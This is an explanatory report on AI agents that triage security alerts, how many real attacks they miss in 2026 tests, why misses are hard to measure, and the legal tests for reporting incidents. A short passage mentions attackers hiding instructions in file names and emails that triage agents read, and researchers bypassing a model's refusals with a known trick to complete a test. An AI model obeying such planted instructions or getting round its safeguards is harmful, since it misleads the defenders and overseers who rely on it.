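# AI systems in incident detection and regulatory reporting: missed incidents and accountability

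## What a reportable incident is and where AI enters the process

Incident reporting is an organisation's duty to tell a public authority when something serious has gone wrong with the systems it runs. Laws in the European Union, the United States and elsewhere place this duty on hospitals, banks, energy suppliers, listed companies and the firms that run computer systems for them, often with deadlines of hours or days. An organisation has to notice an incident before it can report it, and noticing increasingly depends on artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems sort the warnings that security software produces and so determine which ones a person reviews. If such a system dismisses the sign of a real attack, the people who file reports may never learn of the attack. Developers of advanced AI models face a similar problem because they rely on monitors (automated systems, often AI models themselves,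 that review the behaviour of AI systems and raise alerts) to learn what their models have done.

A missing report also raises the question of who should answer for it. An accountability gap exists when an organisation has failed to meet a duty and there is no person or body who should answer for the failure, either legally or as a matter of fairness.

### Why regulators require reports

The preamble to NIS2, the European Union's main directive on the cybersecurity of essential services, gives the EU's reasons for requiring incident reports. An early report helps contain an attack before it spreads and lets the victim ask for assistance. A fuller, later report lets the organisation and its sector learn from the incident. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gives similar reasons on its page about the US reporting law, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure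 Act of 2022 (CIRCIA)*. It wants to send help to victims, spot trends across sectors and warn other potential victims.

Much of the benefit of reporting goes to outsiders. A company that reports a break-in faces embarrassment and perhaps a fine, while its report warns other potential targets. This is a fair argument for requiring companies to report. It also means that a failure to report can harm people who have no way of knowing that a report is missing.

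The reporting duty covers only a small part of what happens on a network. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets, even a user logging in. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause. The guide takes its definition of "incident" from US federal law, which includes imminent threats and breaches of security policy as well as actual harm to information or systems. *Incident Reporting*, a leaflet from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, defines an incident more narrowly, as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. The narrower sense is more useful for tracing missed reports, so an incident here means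 an event that did compromise security or safety, whether or not anyone has noticed it.

A reportable incident is one that meets a law's test for notifying an authority. Under NIS2, the test concerns severe disruption of services, financial loss, or considerable damage to other people. The organisation makes the first judgement itself, in what the directive's preamble calls an "initial assessment", so reporting depends on the organisation's view of its own network.

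### From recorded activity to a filed report

Most sizeable organisations rely on a security operations centre (SOC), an in-house or hired team that monitors their systems and handles alerts. According to Hubbard in *The Augmented Analyst*, every SOC does the same core things: it collects data, detects threats in the data, sorts the resulting alerts, investigates the ones that matter and responds to real threats.

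Detection starts with collecting logs, the running records that computers, networks and cloud services keep of logins, file transfers, configuration changes and other activity. A large enterprise can log tens or hundreds of billions of events a day, according to practitioner reports cited in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026). Detection software compares these events with rules and learned patterns. When something matches, it raises an alert, an automatic warning that the activity may be harmful.

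The next step is triage, the first sorting of alerts into those to close and those to investigate. Junior staff, known as tier 1 analysts, traditionally do this work. They look up the user, the machine and the recent history, then either close the alert as harmless or escalate it to someone with more authority or expertise. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents for tier 1 work, notes that a closed alert may receive no further review, so a real attack behind it goes undetected.

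An escalated alert goes to more experienced analysts, who work out what happened, which machines the intruder reached and what data was taken. If the findings meet the organisation's criteria, someone declares an incident. The legal work begins only then, when lawyers, privacy officers or compliance staff compare the facts with the wording of each law that might apply. In the NIST guide, Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to name in advance the people who will contact regulators, and to have management approve the contact. Someone then fills in the reporting form.

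AI can be used at nearly every one of these points. *CyberAId* (2026) is a design for financial firms in which one software agent triages and dispatches work for the analysts, another reconstructs the timeline of an attack, and others draft the notifications that EU law requires. *Accelerating Incident Response* (2026) describes a narrower tool, in which a language model reads technical evidence from malware analysis and fills in the Italian data protection authority's breach form, which a person then reviews, verifies and submits. Some of this is already in use. Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), and one engineer who had been testing automated report-writing later told them that it had gone into production.

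Mistakes are easier to catch at the end of the process, when a notification is drafted, than at the start, during triage. A named person reads the draft before it goes out, whereas a triage verdict of "harmless" produces a closed ticket among thousands.

### How few alerts are real

SOCs have little choice but to automate triage. Fuchs (2026) writes in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* that enterprises face more than 3,000 alerts a day, and that in many organisations nearly half go uninvestigated. Analysts under this load develop shortcuts. Ndichu and colleagues mention rules that suppress whole classes of alert, and skimming by the tool's severity score. The NIST guide recommends technical filtering to reduce the data to an amount people can read.

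Almost all alerts are harmless. The base rate is the share of alerts that are real incidents. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large security operations centre (SOC), where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. Other sites may differ, but an organisation with the same rate and 3,000 alerts a day would see a genuine one roughly every three days.

Accuracy is a misleading measure when the base rate is this low. A system that closed every alert would be right 99.99% of the time and would catch nothing. The measure that matters for reporting is recall, the share of real incidents that the system catches. If ten real incidents occur and the system flags eight, recall is 80%, and the two it judged harmless or did not flag are false negatives. A false positive is a warning about something innocent. False positives take up analysts' time and analysts complain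 about them, but nobody complains about a false negative, at least at first.

### Three degrees of delegation

"Using AI" covers very different arrangements, and for reporting the important difference is who has the last word on an alert.

- The AI recommends. It ranks the alert, gathers background and proposes a verdict, and a person closes or escalates.
- The AI decides and people check some decisions, either a random sample or the cases that look unusual.
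- The AI decides alone. People see what it escalates and nothing else.

*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) divides the same range into five levels, from manual work to full autonomy. At one of the middle levels, software handles routine detections and waits for an analyst's approval before any critical action. Cutting a server off from the network is clearly critical, but closing an alert changes nothing on the network, so an approval rule that looks adequate on paper may well let software close alerts without human review.

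Partial checking also gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose the AI closes nearly all of 3,000 alerts a day and staff recheck 60 closures picked at random. Any particular mistake then has about a one-in-fifty chance of being caught that way. Review arrangements may also drift from their original design. One SOC manager, speaking to Thurner and colleagues, expected that people would see the tool working, skip a review because skipping is easier, then skip it again, until the model was making more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing. The underlying tendency to accept a machine's output, or its lack of output, without enough checking is called automation bias.

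The best recent figures on AI use in SOCs come from the SANS Institute, a security training and research organisation. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) reports that 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools, 36% as a defined part of SOC operations and 43% outside any defined workflow. The sample of 444 may lean towards early adopters, because the largest group, 81 people, came from the cybersecurity industry itself (SANS, 2026). A second SANS survey, of 536 practitioners and 57 leaders, found that 78% of organisations now actively use AI in cybersecurity, up from 50% in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges*. Over the same period, the share reporting "significant shortcomings" in threat detection and response rose from 45% to 63%.

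These numbers show that SOCs use AI but do not measure how much it decides, since an analyst who asks a chatbot to explain a log file and a SOC that lets a model close alerts overnight would both answer yes. The 43% figure is perhaps more worrying for accountability, because a SOC that uses AI outside any defined workflow probably has no written rule about which decisions a person must make.

Most of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed preferred assistance to automation in triage, and most worried above all about missing attacks. Some of the interviews date from early 2025, so their complaints about the models' limitations may be out of date. Even then, the security chief of an enterprise with more than 150,000 employees was already using a language model on "impossible traveler" alerts, which fire when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short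 time, and considered automation essential at that volume of alerts.

### What a closed alert decides

In an invented case, a company listed in New York runs IT services for hospitals in Europe and receives 3,000 alerts a day. On day 1, its AI closes an alert about an odd administrator login as harmless. An intruder copies customer and staff account records. On day 24, an outside researcher reports the theft to the company. By then, about 72,000 alerts have come in. The company has to consider US securities law because of its listing, NIS2 because it manages IT services for others, and EU data protection law because the records contain personal data.

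The AI's task on day 1 was to judge whether this login looked like a technical attack. Its task did not include deciding whether the company had to notify a regulator, and it may have had little of the information needed to do so. Under NIS2, the organisation's initial assessment should consider how important the affected systems are to its services, how severe the threat is and what the organisation has learned from similar incidents. The number of customers affected can matter too. A login that scores low on technical severity can still give access to legally important records. But the company's lawyers assess only the incidents that reach them, so when a system closes an alert at triage, the incident is treated as not reportable without a legal assessment.

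In practice, the answer stands until someone reopens the matter, and until then no one tracks a reporting deadline. But it is not final in law. A regulator or court may later ask when the company reached awareness, the legal state of knowledge that starts the deadline, and may take a different view of what the company should have known on day 1.

This fault predates AI. Tired analysts also dismiss real attacks, and an alert that nobody opens has the same legal consequences as one that a machine dismisses. If nearly half of alerts went uninvestigated before, an AI that reads all of them might well miss fewer incidents than the analysts it relieves. However, managers can see a backlog of unopened alerts, whereas an empty queue looks like finished work even if the AI has dismissed real incidents. Nick Mitropoulos, a SANS instructor who comments in Crowley's survey report, warns of "the quiet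 comfort of the dashboard that shows green". The usual performance figures do little to reveal these misses. The number of incidents handled, which 70% of SOCs in the survey report, has been the most common metric for ten years running, but it excludes incidents dismissed during triage.

An intruder missed at triage can still be found later. Later steps in an attack may set off further alerts, and SOCs also act on other sources. In the same survey, 77% said user reports trigger a response, and 63% named evidence from threat hunting, in which analysts search for intruders without waiting for an alert. In the example, the second chance comes when the researcher arrives 23 days after the login. The company can still file a report then, and other hospital suppliers can still learn from it, but it is too late for the early warning that might have helped them while the intruder was at work.

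## How AI triage works and how many real incidents it misses

A triage agent is a program built around a language model that decides whether to close or escalate an alert. The model reads the alert, then repeatedly chooses records to look up and reads the results until it reaches a verdict. In tests published in 2026, such agents wrongly closed between 0% and about 90% of attack alerts. The agent's design, the model it uses and the difficulty of the test all contribute to that spread.

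### One alert from arrival to verdict

Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou built an AI agent while working as entry-level analysts in a university SOC. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (2026) follows a real alert through the agent. The agent runs on gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, so the SOC's data never leaves its own network. The agent's instructions set out the steps an analyst would take and warn against relying too much on reputation scores.

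The alert contained little more than two network addresses, a time and the name of a known backdoor, a hidden way into a machine. It suggested that a computer inside the network had contacted a server that attackers use to control infected machines. The agent then took six steps.

1. It searched the network logs for traffic between the two addresses and found the connections.
2. It looked up the server on VirusTotal, a service that pools the verdicts of many security scanners. Of 95 scanners, 17 flagged the server's domain name and none flagged its numerical address.
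3. It searched a second set of security logs for the internal address of the computer involved.
4. It matched that address to a named device, using records of which device held which address at the time.
5. It looked up the device's owner in the organisation's user directory.
6. It wrote a report concluding that the computer was probably compromised, and recommended isolating it and blocking the server.

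At the second step, an agent that looked up only the numerical address would have received a clean result and might have closed the alert.

The system logs every lookup, so an analyst can retrace the investigation. The final report contains the verdict, the reasoning and the evidence, and in this trial a person reviewed it. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, the study of tier 1 agents, used a more detailed log, which recorded each query with its results and separated queries that failed from those that ran and found nothing. An investigator who later asks why an agent closed an alert will need that distinction.

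Banstola and colleagues also describe a ticket that their agent got wrong. An alert flagged a possible attack on a web server's database, and the agent classified it as an attack based on the alert's label and VirusTotal's results. An analyst then told it to read the traffic, which showed a request for an ordinary image. The word "Reverse" in the image's file name had triggered the detection rule. The mistake wasted a few minutes. If an agent instead closed an alert about a real attack because the sender had a clean reputation, the log would be just as detailed, but in a SOC where the agent closes alerts on its own, nobody would have a reason to read it.

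### How agents differ from rules and classifiers

Older triage software follows a fixed procedure, using rules or trained classifiers. A rule closes or escalates an alert when the alert meets a written condition, such as a severity score below a set level. A classifier is trained on alerts that analysts have already judged, then scores each new alert and closes those below a threshold. Banstola and colleagues cite one classifier, AACT, that cut the workload of a real SOC by more than 60%, though they add that such systems need frequent retraining.

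Neither kind of software looks for more evidence when the evidence it has is inconclusive. An agent can, and this is its main advantage. But searching also allows a mistake that a simple rule cannot make. The agent can search in the wrong place, find nothing and take that as a sign that all is well.

### What the larger tests found

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (October 2026) reports the largest test. The researchers replayed four days of recorded network activity that included a staged attack, and gave each agent the same 1,247 alerts, one at a time. The attack had set off 225 of them. The agents had to search the logs for any information beyond the alert itself.

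All the agents in the main comparison used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, but they organised the work in five ways. The simplest ran up to three lookups and gave a verdict in a single pass. Another searched step by step, and a third took a majority vote over three separate investigations. The remaining two checked their own work, one by reviewing its verdict and the other by writing and answering questions about it.

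Every agent missed a large share of the 225 attack alerts by closing them. The single-pass agent did best and still closed 91 (40.4%). The majority vote closed 54.2%, and the agent with the checking questions closed 70.2%. These misses barely show in overall accuracy. The single-pass agent wrongly escalated only one harmless alert, so it judged about 93% of all alerts correctly, as calculated from the study's other results. An agent that closed every alert would have been 82% accurate.

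The researchers then built their own design, AIDA, which divides the work between several agents and requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. On the same alerts with the same model, AIDA missed 7 of 225, or 3.1%. It sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, while the other five designs sent between 8.5% and 14.0%. It also cost more to run, at about 11 cents per alert, compared with under 2 cents for the cheapest of the other designs. A SOC with 3,000 alerts a day would spend roughly $330 daily instead of $50.

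These percentages count alerts, not incidents. All 225 attack alerts came from one campaign, and 220 of them came from two kinds of scanning, in which the attacker probes a website for weak points. Even the worst agent escalated 67 alerts from this campaign, so in a real SOC the attack would have reached an analyst many times. But scanning is often the least serious part of an attack. Only two alerts concerned the attacker gaining higher privileges on a machine, which is much closer to an actual compromise. AIDA missed one of those two, and it missed all three alerts about a third kind of scanning. Five alerts are too few to support a conclusion, as the researchers acknowledge, but most of AIDA's misses fell in these rare categories.

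The results of a second scenario, which included password cracking, remote control of a machine and data theft, are somewhat reassuring. Only 20 of the 337 alerts in the sample (about 6%) were attack alerts, and AIDA missed one of them.

The choice of model matters at least as much as the design. When the researchers ran AIDA with five downloadable models on a smaller set containing 54 attack alerts, one model missed none and another missed 49. The larger version of gpt-oss, the model family that Banstola and colleagues chose for privacy reasons, missed 21. Model size did not predict the ranking, and a small model, Qwen3.5 9B, missed only four. A SOC therefore cannot assume that a published miss rate applies to the same design with a different model.

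*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower miss rates on an easier test. Four models had to classify each of 135 alerts, 55 real and 80 false, as a true or false positive. Each alert came with a file of the network traffic around it, so the agent had to interpret the evidence but did not have to find it. The totals below add up the results for the paper's two collections of traffic.

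| Model | Real attacks missed (of 55) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 80) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 (2%) | 7 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 3 (5%) | 0 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 4 (7%) | 12 | 88% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 (15%) | 34 | 69% |

GPT-5 had the highest accuracy but missed three attacks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed one. That difference could easily be chance, but a buyer who compared the two models by accuracy alone would pick the one that missed more. All four models are now out of date, and their successors would probably do better on this test. Better scores would be weak evidence of how they would perform in a live SOC, where an agent must first find which traffic to look at.

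Few studies in this area use real alerts from a working SOC. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) uses alerts from a large company's SOC. Two of the three researchers work at the Chinese technology company Baidu. Their method repeatedly rewrites an agent's instructions until the agent catches every threat in a set of 100 past alerts. For each of four alert types, they then tested the final instructions on 150 later alerts of the same type, and averaged the results over three runs.

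For three types, the agent also caught every threat in the later alerts, although one of those sets contained only five threats. For the fourth, which concerned suspicious programs running on a computer, recall fell to 80.7%, meaning the agent missed about 12 of 60 threats. The method accepts only instructions that catch every threat in past alerts, but this did not guarantee perfect recall on new ones.

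In the same study, accuracy and recall moved in opposite directions most clearly on alerts about stolen password data. A competing method that aimed for accuracy judged 87% of the later alerts correctly but missed half of the threats. The recall-first method judged only 54% correctly but missed no threats, and all its errors were harmless alerts that it passed to a person.

Chen and colleagues count an alert as a threat if the company's analysts escalated it. If an analyst had wrongly closed an alert about a real attack and the agent then closed it too, the test would record a correct answer. The study therefore measures the agent's agreement with analysts and does not count incidents that the analysts missed.

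### Tests that carry little weight

Banstola and colleagues give a valuable account of how an agent works, but their trial covers only eight tickets, and they tested a tool they had built themselves. They report that the agent cut the average time per ticket by about 40%, but their timings add up to 105 minutes by hand and 68 with the agent, a saving of 36%. They did not measure missed attacks, and eight tickets would have been too few to produce a useful rate.

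*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent against fixed rules on six synthetic alerts. The agent had 100% recall and the rules had 75%. With only six alerts, 75% recall means the rules caught three of four attacks, so the agent caught one more.

Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports on analysts who investigated simulated cases with and without a commercial product, Dropzone AI. With the product, they finished 45–61% faster and were 22–29% more accurate. The published summary promotes the product's benefits and gives no rate of missed attacks. The study also tested people working with an AI rather than an AI that closes alerts by itself.

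Some benchmarks do not test triage. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) criticises an earlier suite, CyberSOCEval, for relying largely on multiple-choice questions, which do not require the model to find evidence in raw logs. Newer benchmarks are more demanding. *OrgForge-IT* requires agents to search 51 days of simulated company records for signs of a malicious insider. *LEGION* (November 2026) simulates a company and adds harmless activity that looks like an attack, so an agent that only matches suspicious patterns will raise many false alarms.

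### Why agents close real attacks

The October study provides the strongest evidence on why AI triage misses attacks, because it includes full transcripts of all 6,235 investigations. The step-by-step agent closed 98.6% of attack alerts when it found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. Across the five designs, 211 of the 602 missed attacks followed investigations that found no records.

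An empty search result can mean that nothing happened, that the agent searched the wrong hour or misspelled a machine's name, or that the organisation never collected the relevant log. None of the five designs checked which was true. Four of the five gathered fewer useful results before closing an alert than before escalating one, even though only closing ends the matter. The exception was AIDA, which made about twice as many lookups before closing as before escalating.

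The practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed also blamed missing information, which many attributed to their own organisations. One engineer described customers who had bought security products that did not work together or that nobody had switched on. An agent cannot search logs that do not exist, so a better model would not solve this part of the problem.

Agents also lack information that isn't in any log. A SOC manager told the interviewers that a model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as data theft, because both involve large encrypted transfers at night. Telling the agent about the backups would fix the false alarm, but it could also lead the agent to close an alert about a real theft during the backup window.

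Triage happens in steps, and an early mistake can ruin all the later ones. Jajodia and colleagues saw this in a second, harder test, in which models worked through 25 complete incidents by answering a series of questions about each. For example, a model that failed to extract a malicious file from the network traffic could not answer any of the later questions about that file. Such failures were the leading cause of wrong or missing answers for the two best models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model failed on nearly a fifth of the questions, and the better one fully solved only 8 of the 25 incidents.

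In the October study, asking the model to check its own work introduced more errors than it corrected. The agent that reviewed its own verdicts corrected 16 mistakes but turned 79 correct verdicts into wrong ones. The agent that wrote questions to check its work corrected 25 mistakes but made 132 correct verdicts wrong. This second agent had caught 121 attack alerts before its review and 67 after it. The reviews mostly went over the same evidence with the earlier reasoning still in view, so they had little chance of finding what the first search had missed.

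Adding more agents is a common remedy, and AIDA is an example. One agent investigates and proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides. In the main test, the third agent overruled the first 31 times and was right every time. All 31 cases were harmless alerts that the first agent had proposed escalating, so the extra agents removed false alarms but caught no attacks that the first agent had missed. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the first agent alone and the full team each missed four. AIDA's low miss rate seems to come mainly from how its first agent searches and from its stricter rule for closing alerts.

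AIDA missed one attack in the second scenario, when an error passed from one agent to the next. The first agent searched for a web address that appeared only once in a long series of probes. The search returned only the original alert, so the activity looked isolated. The other two agents worked from the same evidence and reached the same conclusion.

**Unfamiliar attacks.** Several practitioners expected language models to fail on attacks that differ from anything in their training data. One engineer argued that the most capable intruders write their own tools, so no model could have seen those tools. Another worried that a model helping to rank alerts would favour common threats over rare and sophisticated ones. A security chief disagreed, saying that the attacks on their organisation had stayed largely the same over five to ten years.

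The tests offer only indirect evidence that AI triage misses new kinds of attack, and the interviews record only what practitioners expect. AIDA missed some alerts of rare types, and Chen and colleagues found that recall dropped on later alerts. But the staged attacks in the public datasets use well-known techniques, so nobody has measured how often current agents miss a truly new one.

**Settings that reduce noise.** Judging triage software by how many alerts it removes can favor software that misses attacks, and a SOC that automates triage to reduce its alert load will be tempted to judge it that way. In the October study, the majority-vote agent sent the fewest alerts to analysts, only 8.5%, and missed more than half of the attack alerts. Attack alerts made up 18% of that test, so any agent that escalated only 8.5% of alerts had to miss most of the attack alerts.

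When a SOC raises a classifier's threshold or rewrites an agent's instructions after complaints about false alarms, it may remove real alerts along with the harmless ones. Chen and colleagues found that when they removed parts of their method, accuracy on past alerts usually stayed the same or improved while recall fell. A team that tracked only accuracy would have missed the fall in recall.

Most of the practitioners interviewed wanted models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to a person. This is sensible as long as the person has time to check. If false alarms pile up again, so will the pressure to tune the models to raise fewer of them.

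**Interference and refusal.** Attackers can hide instructions in text that an agent reads, such as file names, web requests and emails. Many of the practitioners raised this risk without prompting, and one said that no reliable defence existed yet. The tests described here do not measure this risk. Models may also refuse to process malicious material. GPT-5 produced policy-violation errors in the experiments by Jajodia and colleagues, who used a known trick to bypass its restrictions and finish their test. A SOC needs a rule for alerts that the model refuses to process, and the safe rule is to send them to a person.

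### Why misses are hard to count

The published tests use alerts already known to be real or false, but a working security operations center (SOC) doesn't have that information, and the number of alerts makes it very difficult to get.

Suppose that a SOC receives 3,000 alerts a day and that three of them come from real incidents, with one alert per incident. This is ten times the base rate of 0.01% that Ndichu and colleagues cite, so misses are easier to find in this example than at a site with that rate. The AI catches 95% of the real incidents and escalates 300 harmless alerts a day.

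With three real incidents a day, the AI then misses 5% of them, or about 55 a year. Its accuracy is 90%, and nearly all of its errors are false alarms. If the SOC adjusted the AI so that it escalated only 30 harmless alerts a day but caught only half of the real incidents, accuracy would rise to 99% and missed incidents would rise to about 550 a year.

With the original settings, the AI closes about 2,700 alerts a day. Roughly one in 18,000 of these is a real incident, so the AI misses about 0.15 incidents a day. Staff could look for missed incidents by rechecking a random sample of closed alerts. If they recheck 1%, or 27 alerts a day, each missed incident has a 1% chance of being in the sample. They would then expect to find 0.15 × 0.01 = 0.0015 missed incidents a day, or one in about 667 days. By then, the AI will have missed about 100. This estimate also assumes that reviewers recognise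 every real incident in the sample, although they often defer to the AI's decision.

A sample with no missed incidents only limits how common they can be. Suppose staff spend nearly four months rechecking 3,000 random closures and find no missed incidents. If *p* is the share of all closures that were missed incidents, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)^3000. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.001, so the SOC can say with 95% confidence only that the share is below 0.1%.

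If 0.1% of the 2,700 daily closures were real incidents, the AI would miss 2.7 of the three incidents that occur each day. The clean sample is therefore consistent with an AI that catches 95% of incidents or one that catches 10%. To show with the same confidence that the AI misses no more than 0.15 incidents a day, staff would need to recheck about 54,000 closures in a row without finding a missed incident. At 27 rechecks a day, this would take five and a half years, and the AI would probably have changed several times by then.

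A real incident often sets off several alerts, which improves the odds of catching at least one. The extra alerts help less if the AI's mistakes are not independent. For example, if the AI closes one alert because the organisation does not collect a certain log, it will probably close the next alert of that kind for the same reason.

A SOC can do better than random rechecks by concentrating on the riskiest closures or by planting test attacks. It can also count the incidents it discovers in other ways, such as through a customer's complaint, but this gives only a minimum for the number missed. To calculate recall, the SOC would have to know how many real incidents occurred, including those nobody has found.

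Small benchmarks leave a similar uncertainty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed one of 55 attacks, or about 2%, in the test by Jajodia and colleagues. With so few attacks, the true miss rate on alerts like these could be as high as about 10%. In the example with about 1,100 incidents a year, the system would miss about 20 at the 2% rate and about 110 at the 10% rate.

### How human triage compares

An AI that misses 55 incidents a year may still be an improvement. According to Fuchs, many organisations leave nearly half of their alerts uninvestigated. As a rough comparison, if the analysts in the example skipped a random half of the alerts and judged the rest perfectly, they would miss 1.5 incidents a day, or about 550 a year, ten times as many as the AI.

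The comparison underrates the analysts by assuming that they pick alerts at random. They usually read the alerts with the highest severity scores first, and those are more likely to be real. But to match the AI, they would have to leave no more than one in twenty of the real incidents in the unread half and make no mistakes with the rest. Tired people working through a long queue are unlikely to manage this.

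None of the tests reports how many of the same attacks unaided analysts would have missed, so they do not settle whether AI misses fewer incidents than analysts do. Chen and colleagues treat the analysts' decisions as correct, and the Cloud Security Alliance's summary gives only speed and accuracy. To compare them, a SOC would have to measure its AI and its analysts on the same alerts, and few SOCs are likely to have a record of what their analysts used to miss.

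The pattern of mistakes may matter as well as the number. In the October study, all five of the simpler designs missed the same 26 of the 225 attack alerts, but at least one design caught each of the other 199. Different ways of investigating miss different attacks. A team of analysts has some of this variety, since one analyst may notice an alert that another would dismiss. A single AI with a single set of instructions has less. When Jajodia and colleagues ran two models three times on the same incidents, the scores varied little on most types of task. An intruder who finds a technique that the AI dismisses can probably use it again without being caught.

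## Deciding whether an incident meets the legal test for reporting

An organisation that has found an incident may still have no duty to report it. Reporting laws set different tests because they have different purposes. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects the people whose data an organisation holds. NIS2 protects those who depend on essential services, and US securities rules protect investors. The US critical infrastructure law, CIRCIA, is meant to show the government who is attacking essential services and how. A theft of personal records can therefore be reportable under one law but not another.

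The rules stood as follows in December 2026.

| Law | Test | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk | 72 hours after awareness, where feasible | National data protection authority |
| NIS2, Article 23 | An incident that causes or could cause severe service disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others | Early warning within 24 hours of awareness, fuller notification within 72 hours, final report a month after that notification | National cyber incident response team or other competent authority |
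| US securities rules, Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | A cybersecurity incident that the company determines to be material | Four business days after that determination | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which makes the filing public |
| CIRCIA (duty begins when the final rule takes effect) | A "substantial" cyber incident at a covered organisation, or a ransom payment | 72 hours after reasonably believing the incident occurred; 24 hours after paying a ransom | CISA |

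### What the four laws require

**GDPR.** A personal data breach is a security failure that leads to the loss, destruction, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. It can result from an employee's mistake or an attack. Under Article 33, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, an organisation must report a breach unless it is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people. An organisation that cannot tell whether people are at risk therefore has a weak basis for not reporting. AIDA's stricter rule for closing alerts had a similar bias.

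The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must notify the authority. A processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf, must tell the controller without undue delay. Thomas Helbing's *Notification to the Supervisory Authority (Article 33 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, points out that controllers must also keep a record of every breach, including those they do not report. The authority can ask for that record and check the organisation's reasoning, but the record will not include a breach that an AI missed at triage.

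**NIS2.** The directive's term for a reportable incident is "significant". The words "capable of causing" in Article 23 mean that an organisation may have to report an incident before any damage has occurred. Each EU country writes the directive into its own law, so details vary. For cloud providers, data centres, managed service providers (firms that run other organisations' IT) and several other digital businesses, however, the European Commission has set more exact criteria in Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, which applies directly across the EU. Under that regulation, a managed service provider has a significant incident if, among other things:

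- it loses or could lose more than €500,000 or 5% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower;
- its service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes;
- its service is restricted for over an hour for more than 5% of its EU users or more than a million of them, whichever is smaller;
- a suspected malicious act compromises data related to the service.

The last criterion has no minimum number of records or users.

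Since December 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required companies listed in the United States to disclose material cybersecurity incidents on Form 8-K, the form for significant news between regular financial reports. Foreign companies that file under a separate regime use another form. The US Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. For events that may or may not happen, such as the loss of a customer, the court added in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that companies should weigh the probability of the event against its size.

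Unlike the GDPR, which makes reporting the default, Item 1.05 requires a company to file only after it determines that an incident is material. The company must make that determination without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. The rule does not require companies to keep a list of incidents they judged immaterial.

Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022 and left CISA to define who must report and what counts as a substantial incident. CISA's proposed rule of April 2024 covers a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in a system, a serious effect on the safety of operations, and a disruption of business. It also covers unauthorised access through a compromised supplier, such as a cloud or managed service provider. A hospital could therefore have to report an attack that began in another company's network and did not interrupt the hospital's work.

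### What is changing

The CIRCIA reporting duty has not begun. CISA planned to finalize the rule in September, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), but missed that target. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that the rule went to the White House for review on October 1 and was still pending on November 10. It apparently was still unpublished in early December. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA; reporting is voluntary for everyone else. Many comments on the 2024 proposal asked CISA to narrow its scope, so the final definition of a substantial incident may differ from the one above.

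CISA released a new reporting form on November 9. The form has fields for whether the incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider, and it uses MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques, to describe the attacker's behaviour. A SOC's tools already hold much of this information, so software could fill in many of the answers. However, completing the form does not determine whether an incident is substantial enough to report.

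In November 2025, the European Commission proposed relaxing the GDPR's test for reporting a breach as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Organisations would have to report only higher-risk breaches, and they would have 96 hours instead of 72 and use a common template, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. *The EU's digital omnibus*, by the law firm CMS, says the threshold would align with the "high risk" trigger in Article 34, which currently determines when an organisation must inform the affected people.

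The change in threshold matters more than the extra day. At present an organisation must report a breach unless it has grounds to believe that risk is unlikely. Under the proposal it would have to report only if it had grounds to believe that high risk is likely, so missing facts would tend to result in no report. The higher threshold would spare authorities many notifications about minor breaches. The EU's two main data protection bodies supported both it and the longer deadline in February 2026, according to the security vendor Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*. But the change would also give more weight to the organisation's first estimate of the risk, which may rest on a brief AI-written summary.

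None of this is law yet, so the 72-hour deadline and the existing risk test still apply. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed on its negotiating position on October 21, 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the Council rejected the Commission's plan for a single EU-wide portal for incident reports and wants one entry point in each country instead. Negotiations with the European Parliament will begin once Parliament has agreed on its own position.

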